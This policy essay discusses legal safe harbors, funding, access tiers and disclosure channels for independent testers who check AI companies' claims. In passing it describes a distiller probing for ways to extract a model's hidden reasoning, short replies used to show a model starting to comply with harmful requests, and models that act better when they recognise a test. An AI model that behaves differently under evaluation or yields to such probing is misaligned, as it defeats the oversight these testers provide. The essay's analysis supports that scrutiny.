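> You may test our products to find out whether they are safe, secure and as good as we claim, even if our terms of service would otherwise forbid the test. We consider this testing authorized. We will not sue you, report you to the police or close your account for it. If we suspend you by mistake, someone outside the company will hear your appeal. Do not use anyone else's account, disrupt our service, or use our replies to build a competing model. If you come across other people's data, stop, tell us, and do not share it. Give us up to 90 days to fix a security flaw before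 you publish the details. You may publish any other findings at once. If we think your report is wrong, we will send you our evidence before we take any legal step.

The table compares how four acts would fare under HackerOne's standard wording, Anthropic's bug bounty policy and this clause. The answers are interpretations of the text, not legal advice.

| Act | Sample clause | HackerOne's safe harbors | Anthropic's bug bounty policy |
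|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's name in an app's network traffic | Protected | Doubtful | Probably not protected |
| Opening files that a company exposed by mistake | Protected until the tester meets other people's data | Probably protected if the tester reports it and takes nothing sensitive | Protected only as far as needed to prove the flaw |
| Collecting thousands of replies by script | Protected unless it disrupts the service or trains a competitor | Probably protected if the aim is to find a flaw | Not protected |
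| Posting users' private data | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Fynn's discovery of the Kimi label shows why a safe harbor needs to define the purpose of a test carefully. The sample clause easily covers the discovery, because Fynn was checking what Cursor had told its customers. Under HackerOne's statement, a lawyer would have to argue that the label was a flaw or an "unintended outcome", and that customers were safer for learning which model they were using. The statement also covers only research that the tester has reported to the company, and Fynn went straight to X. A policy like Anthropic's requires a tester to be looking solely for vulnerabilities, and an embarrassing label probably isn't one.

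Exposed files are harder to cover. If Flock had adopted the sample clause, Benn Jordan could have opened a camera's page and seen that it needed no password. But as soon as strangers appeared in the video, Jordan would have had to stop and notify Flock. The clause would not have covered the demonstration that persuaded readers, in which Jordan and a reporter watched themselves live. A better version might let testers record themselves to prove a fault, as long as they kept nobody else's data.

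Deletion rules protect the people whose data was exposed, but they may leave the tester with no proof if the company later plays down the exposure. Anthropic forbids researchers to retain any data they collect, and the 2024 proposal would have them delete exposed personal data. A good clause would explicitly allow testers to keep the web address, the time and a list of file names.

The sample clause also doesn't settle a case like Adafruit's dispute with Flux. Finding information that a company has left exposed looks like security research, but using it to challenge what the company tells investors is closer to journalism, and few companies would sign a clause that allowed that use.

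Whether a safe harbor should cover bulk collection depends on the scale and purpose of the collection. Comparing a chatbot's advice to different kinds of patient might take several thousand messages, while a rival training a model may want millions. A company could allow, for example, 10,000 automated requests a month without an application and require a short one for more. The promise not to sue would matter less than the promise about accounts, because a rate limit can stop a test without any legal action. Anthropic's program excludes tests of model responses and warns against tools that generate substantial traffic.

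A safe harbor does not protect testers who post users' private data, and it shouldn't. If a chatbot reveals other people's conversations, a tester can prove it with a few redacted examples and a count of the conversations exposed. Publishing the full conversations would add little evidence and would harm the people in them. The company also couldn't stop those people from suing the tester.

### Objections

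A safe harbor gives testers little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. Anthropic's wording gives the company that discretion, and Longpre and colleagues said removing it was the most important condition of a legal safe harbor. HackerOne wants the company and the tester to seek agreement and, if they fail, to look to established best practices. It also says a company shouldn't withdraw protection from research retroactively.

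If the company and the tester still disagree, a court would have to decide, and the tester would need a lawyer to argue that the promise applied. A clearly worded promise should discourage the company from suing and shorten the case if it does, but the tester would still have legal costs.

Companies worry that attackers would pretend to be researchers. This objection seems weak against the legal half of the proposal, since few criminals are likely to wait for a company's permission. Longpre and colleagues also point out that the protection would depend on what the person actually did, so someone who stole data or sold an exploit would have broken the conditions and could still be sued.

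The objection is stronger against protecting accounts from suspension, because companies have to decide quickly and abusers far outnumber testers. Suppose a company suspends 10,000 accounts in a month, and 100 of them belong to good-faith testers. If everyone appeals and the reviewer reinstates 90% of the testers and only 2% of the abusers, the company would restore 90 testers and 198 abusers.

Requiring evidence with each appeal would help reviewers screen out many more abusers. To use invented numbers, if people had to submit a dated plan for their test and only one abuser in 20 faked one, the same reviewer would restore about 10 abusers. The requirement would disadvantage casual testers, since someone who stumbles on a fault one evening won't have written a plan. A company could accept a prompt report of the fault instead.

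A company's promise also binds only that company. HackerOne states that the safe harbor does not bind third parties. This is a particular problem for provenance claims, which usually involve at least two companies. If Cursor had promised not to sue Fynn, the promise wouldn't have bound Moonshot AI, which made Kimi, or Fireworks AI, which supplied it. A tester who examines a small company's chatbot may be sending prompts to a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, which could object under its own rules. A supportive statement from the small company would help in court, but it wouldn't prevent a lawsuit.

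Most of these promises also would not clearly cover a dispute over what the tester publishes. AudioEye sued Adrian Roselli over his statements about its product, not over how he had tested it. Companies will understandably refuse to give up the right to answer a false accusation. Under the sample clause, they would only have to show their evidence first, as Upstage did when Ko accused it of copying a model.

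The hardest objection to answer is that safe harbors are voluntary. Companies that welcome testing are the most likely to adopt one, and they were probably the least likely to sue. A company that threatens its critics can decline to adopt one. To claim protection, testers must also know the program exists, follow its rules, and usually report to the company first, which many reporters and hobbyists won't do.

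Only legislation can protect testers from companies that refuse to offer a safe harbor. Belgium's law on security research protects testers even without the target's consent. An American law modeled on it would need to cover harmful chatbot behavior and false advertising as well as security flaws. It would also need to let people expose a false claim without the official agreement that Belgium requires, because customers may be relying on the claim while testers wait.

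## How can scrutiny be supported without helping abusers?

Any protection for testers will also attract people who only claim to be testing, such as a criminal who describes a break-in as research or a company that describes copying a rival's model as an evaluation. But most tests of AI companies' claims produce nothing an abuser would want, so companies and lawmakers can support them at little risk. The hard trade-off arises only in a minority of safety tests, where proof that a safeguard failed is itself dangerous.

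### Which tests need dangerous outputs

The people who checked Reflection 70B, Composer 2, Claude Code and Solar Open worked from ordinary answers, downloaded weights, network traffic and their own logs, and never needed a model to write anything harmful. An abuser with the same access would get only what any customer can buy or download.

Some capability claims are exceptions. If a company advertises that its model finds security flaws better than a rival's does, an outsider can check the claim only by having both models look for flaws, and someone could use the results in an attack. Claims about skill in laboratory biology raise the same problem.

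Many safety tests are harmless too. A chatbot that gives a child advice about drugs, or claims to be a doctor, produces text that is bad for the child but useless to a criminal. The hard cases are claims that a model won't help anyone build a weapon or write working attack software. (Sexual images of children are a separate problem, because the law forbids making them even to prove a point.)

A tester can reduce the danger by limiting the length of the replies, which most APIs allow. A thirty-word reply may be enough to show that the model started to comply but too short to contain usable instructions. The company could fairly object that the full reply might have been wrong or ended in a refusal, so this method is better for finding possible failures than for proving them.

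### Copying a model under false names

The best-documented abuse is large-scale distillation, or training a model on a rival's replies. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that open accounts in bulk. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

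Some of these accounts came through programs meant to help people like independent testers. Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups because fraudsters exploited them most often.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) later reported larger numbers, attributing over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. At its peak, Alibaba's operation sent nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

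Outside experts dispute how much the copying helps. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article about the February figures in the newsletter Interconnects, judges that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference. It estimates that the other two companies had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which it considers enough to improve a model meaningfully but not crucial. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data mostly helps get training started and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning.

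Both writers have helped build models with distilled data, so they have reasons to defend the practice, and Anthropic has reasons to exaggerate the threat. Anthropic answers that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies took. The summer figures also make the argument about small volumes look outdated, but not the argument about reinforcement learning.

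Independent testers have more to fear from measures against distillation than from distillation itself, which is copying a model by training on its outputs. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which named six Chinese companies and advised American ones on how to respond. It lists "immediate maximum usage from new accounts" as a warning sign. A hobbyist who opens an account to run a benchmark can fit that description.

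The agencies also recommend subtly altering replies to suspected distillers. If a company did this to an honest tester by mistake, the model would score lower than advertised, and the tester might accuse the company of inflating its score. Blocking the account would be less misleading, because the tester would know about it.

Request volume helps to distinguish outside testers from abusers, but not completely. A careful benchmark might take 4,000 requests, while the smallest operation in Anthropic's February report made over 150,000. But Anthropic also describes a trial run of about 12,000 requests, only three times as many as the benchmark, in which one company tried a different trick each time to extract Claude's hidden reasoning.

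More reliable signs of abusive distillation are similar prompts spread over hundreds of accounts with false names, and users who keep coming back after a ban. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* argues that companies and lawmakers should call this conduct jailbreaking or abuse, because distillation itself is a standard technique. Elon Musk, asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, answered "Partly". The article also warns that broad rules could hurt academics and small companies most.

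The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously, would create a public list of "AI Model Extraction Attackers". In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but objects that its definition of extraction relies heavily on breaches of terms of service. Maldonado would instead define the offense as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and add safe harbors for academic research and security testing.

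Testers would be well protected if a violation required both giving false information and extracting the model's abilities. An adult who registers as a 13-year-old to test a chatbot gives false information but doesn't extract the model's abilities. Someone who runs a large benchmark under their own name would also be protected, even if the benchmark counted as extraction, because they gave no false information.

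### Criminals, stolen data and vandalism

Criminals also use the channels that companies set up for researchers. Anthropic's September report describes a suspected affiliate of the hacking group ShinyHunters who broke into companies and extorted them. The attacker claimed to have also collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims. If that is true, receiving a bounty doesn't prove good faith, and a safe harbor should consider what a person did before reporting a bug.

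Publishing private data can be a form of extortion. Suspected affiliates of the same group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. This is another reason to exclude such leaks from safe harbors.

An accurate exposure can also anger people who then do damage. Anderson (2026) reported in *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* that vandals had attacked Flock's cameras in at least 36 states, sawing them down, shooting at them, painting them and driving cars into them. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said that people were "being amped up" without learning that they were committing a felony.

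Anderson links the vandalism to a general dislike of surveillance and to police misuse of the cameras, such as officers stalking former partners. The report doesn't connect it to Benn Jordan's discovery that some of the cameras were open to the internet. Opponents have also had plenty of success by legal means. According to the camera-mapping project DeFlock, at least 100 cities have switched off their cameras or canceled contracts with Flock or similar companies.

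Testers should not be held responsible for every crime that follows a true report, but they can leave out details that would help someone cause harm and add nothing to the evidence, such as the web address of a camera that is still open or the name of the engineer who set it up.

### What an honest test costs

Suppose a tester wants to check a company's claim that its model beats a rival's. The tester gives 400 tasks to both models and repeats each task five times:

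400 × 5 × 2 = 4,000 runs.

This calculation uses an assumed price for both models of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, which is what Claude Opus 4.6 cost when Anthropic released it in early 2026. Prices vary a lot, so a real tester would need to redo the calculation.

| Kind of task | Tokens read per run | Tokens written per run | Cost of 4,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | 500 | 1,000 | $110 |
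| Hard question with long reasoning | 1,000 | 15,000 | $1,520 |
| Coding task done by an agent | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | $22,000 |

An agent reads so much text because it sends the whole session back to the model at every step. Companies usually charge much less for text the model has just read. If nine-tenths of the reading cost a tenth of the normal price, the coding test would cost $5,800. Few hobbyists could pay that, but a newspaper or a small foundation could.

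The tester could also run every task once, for a fifth of the price, and pay for the other four rounds only if the model seems to fall short. This wouldn't add false alarms, provided the tester doesn't accuse anyone until all five rounds are finished.

Testing takes time as well as money. If a person spends one minute marking each reply, 4,000 replies take 67 hours. Volunteers therefore need much less time for tests that a program can mark, such as whether code runs, than for tests of whether advice is good.

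### Credits, grants and lawyers

Companies can most easily help with API credits, which cost them less than cash. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered $1 billion in credits in September 2026, but to people who defend computer systems against attack. OpenAI's program for researchers offers $1,000, which would pay for the short test nine times but for only about two-thirds of the long-reasoning test. OpenAI's credits also presumably don't buy replies from a rival's model, which make up half the cost of any comparison.

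A tester who depends on a company's credits may hesitate to embarrass it, and the company can stop renewing them. To address this problem for professional auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the industry. They also want the field to find ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company under audit.

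Volunteers don't need all of this, but anyone who publishes a result should say who paid for the tokens. It would be better still if several companies paid into a shared pool and an independent group chose the testers, so that no company knew which credits were used to test its product.

Foundation grants avoid the company's influence but expose testers to the funder's. A foundation that worries about AI may prefer applicants who expect to find something alarming, and a rival might pay for tests through a friendly nonprofit. One remedy is to fund tests regardless of what they find. A grant could require the tester to publish the plan beforehand and the result afterwards, even if the company's claim turns out to be true. Readers would then also see some of the unremarkable results that testers rarely post.

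Legal help matters most when a threatening letter arrives. A fund that answered 100 letters a year at $2,000 each and defended five lawsuits at $100,000 each would need $700,000 a year, and its existence would probably discourage some letters. In 2023 Google helped start the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, but someone who shows that a benchmark score is false may not count as a security researcher.

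A defense fund could also pay to defend someone who is wrong. MeetingTV says that a mistaken security report destroyed its business, and it would be worse off if a charity had paid the other side's lawyers. A fund could reduce this risk by asking to see the tester's data first and requiring prompt correction of any errors.

### Access in steps

Companies have begun to give more access to people who prove their identity, for the minority of tests that are dangerous. In the simplest arrangement, anyone can use the public product, registered testers with a short written plan get higher limits, and only people with a verified identity and a good reason get models that will handle dangerous subjects.

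OpenAI offers the highest level of access for security work. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) describes two levels of the company's Daybreak program. Daybreak Blue removes some of the guardrails on OpenAI's models, and Daybreak Red gives access to models built for cybersecurity. One of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, is available only to approved users and, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, rarely refuses authorized research into software flaws.

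Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology after studying how people had used Claude. In two cases, researchers were redesigning venoms and toxins, apparently to develop medicines, though the same work could produce poisons. Anthropic's filters let nearly all of it through because they block help with known weapons, and these compounds were new. The company decided that it couldn't determine users' intentions with a filter, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is through programs for trusted users.

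Identity verification can hinder testers. Anthropic already asks some people for identity documents when it suspects abuse, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that the company may ban accounts afterwards for breaches of its terms, with a right to appeal. A tester who has to show a passport can't pose as a child, and critics may not want to give their names to a company that could sue them. Verification should therefore remain a condition for testing dangerous subjects and not be extended to ordinary testing.

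These programs also serve a different purpose from independent scrutiny, which is to help people who use AI to protect other systems. Someone who wants to know whether ChatGPT refuses to write attack software can't find out from a version whose guardrails OpenAI has removed. Testers of safety claims need the normal product and a promise that OpenAI won't close their accounts for testing it.

Governments can also restrict access to models. In June 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after releasing them, because an order from President Trump barred foreign nationals from using them. Later that month OpenAI restricted its new model, Sol, at Trump's request. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed research on Fable and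 found no risks that other public models didn't also pose. While Fable was offline, ordinary customers could not check either side's claims about it.

### Flaw reports, a shared center and bounties

Testers often don't know what to report, when or to whom. Longpre and Appel propose a standard form that gives the system tested, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the company policy it violates. For faults in a model's replies, the tester would add how often the bad reply appears. Including that frequency alone would have improved many of the complaints that spread on social media.

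The form suits safety claims better than capability claims, since an inflated score doesn't violate the company's usage policy. Adding a box for the company's advertised claim, with a link and a date, would fix this. It would also help regulators compare what a company promised with what it delivered.

Longpre and Appel also want a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass each report to everyone affected. A fault in Cursor's Composer 2, for example, might come from Cursor's training or from Kimi. If it came from Kimi, every other product built on Kimi could have it too, and no hobbyist could find and write to all of the companies involved.

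The danger is that more people learn of a flaw before anyone fixes it. If ten companies share a weakness, it stays open until the slowest one fixes it, and each extra recipient might leak it. A central store of unfixed flaws would also tempt thieves. The extortionist who claimed to have collected bounties also seems to have copied bug reports to learn about targets. The center should therefore keep as little detail as possible and delete it once the companies have acted.

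Companies may soon find it easier to share such information among themselves. Senator Schiff's office (2026) announced a bill in July that would let AI developers and other groups exchange warnings about security threats, including distillation, with safeguards against anticompetitive behavior. Independent testers would benefit only if the exchange accepted their reports and told them what was done in response. An exchange that heard mainly from companies could delay embarrassing findings indefinitely, so its rules should set a date after which testers may publish.

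*OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised its top bug bounty in November to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws. Extending bounties beyond security, as Longpre and Appel propose, would reward useful work that nobody pays for now. But the company would still choose which faults count, and it could require silence as a condition of payment. A company bounty makes little sense for false advertising, because the company already knows what its own tests showed. A consumer group or an insurer would be a more natural sponsor.

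### Secure test environments

A secure test environment is a closed system where testers can run dangerous tests without taking the results out. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for giving independent third parties secure access so they can run better tests. They are concerned that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and may behave better as a result.

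Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to protect a company's secrets during an audit. A few members of the audit team could read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI model could summarize documents that are too sensitive to show to anyone.

Hobbyists would rarely be admitted to such a place, but they could send in a test. Staff would run it and return only the counts, for example that the model gave dangerous help in 12 of 500 attempts. Testers would have to trust the staff not to show the questions to the company, which could train its model to pass them. They would also need proof that the tested model was the one customers were using. For both reasons, a university or government laboratory would be a better host than the company.

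### Naming the model and keeping old versions

Lawmakers could help every tester by requiring companies to state which model produced each reply. For example, when Anthropic released Fable 5, the model passed some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model. Anthropic had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document, but users saw no sign of it in the product. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reported that the company apologized and made the switches visible a day after the release.

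A naming rule would also make some deceptions easier to punish. In its September report, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's. The alleged forwarding happened between servers, so customers couldn't have detected it from their network traffic, but Anthropic could see the requests arriving. Outsiders can't confirm the allegation, because Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, hasn't published the underlying records. But if Moonshot had to name the model behind each reply, giving a false name would be a lie rather than an omission.

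The rule would conflict with the security agencies' advice to alter replies subtly. A distiller who can see every switch knows at once which tricks work, and the company that made 12,000 trial requests was looking for that information. As a compromise, companies could announce publicly that they sometimes alter replies, and tell registered testers after a test ends whether their replies were altered. The delay would make this information much less useful to a distiller, but testers would still have it before accusing anyone.

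Keeping old versions available would let others repeat a test after the product has changed. But it is expensive, because each model takes up computing power, and old models may have weaker safeguards. Anthropic found a researcher using Claude for risky work on bird flu viruses. Its filters had confined the researcher to its weakest models, and when Anthropic retired one, the researcher moved to another. Anthropic judged that these models had given only limited help. A company could withdraw an old version from general sale but keep it available to registered testers for a year. It could apply its current filters to that version and make the old filters available only in a secure test environment.
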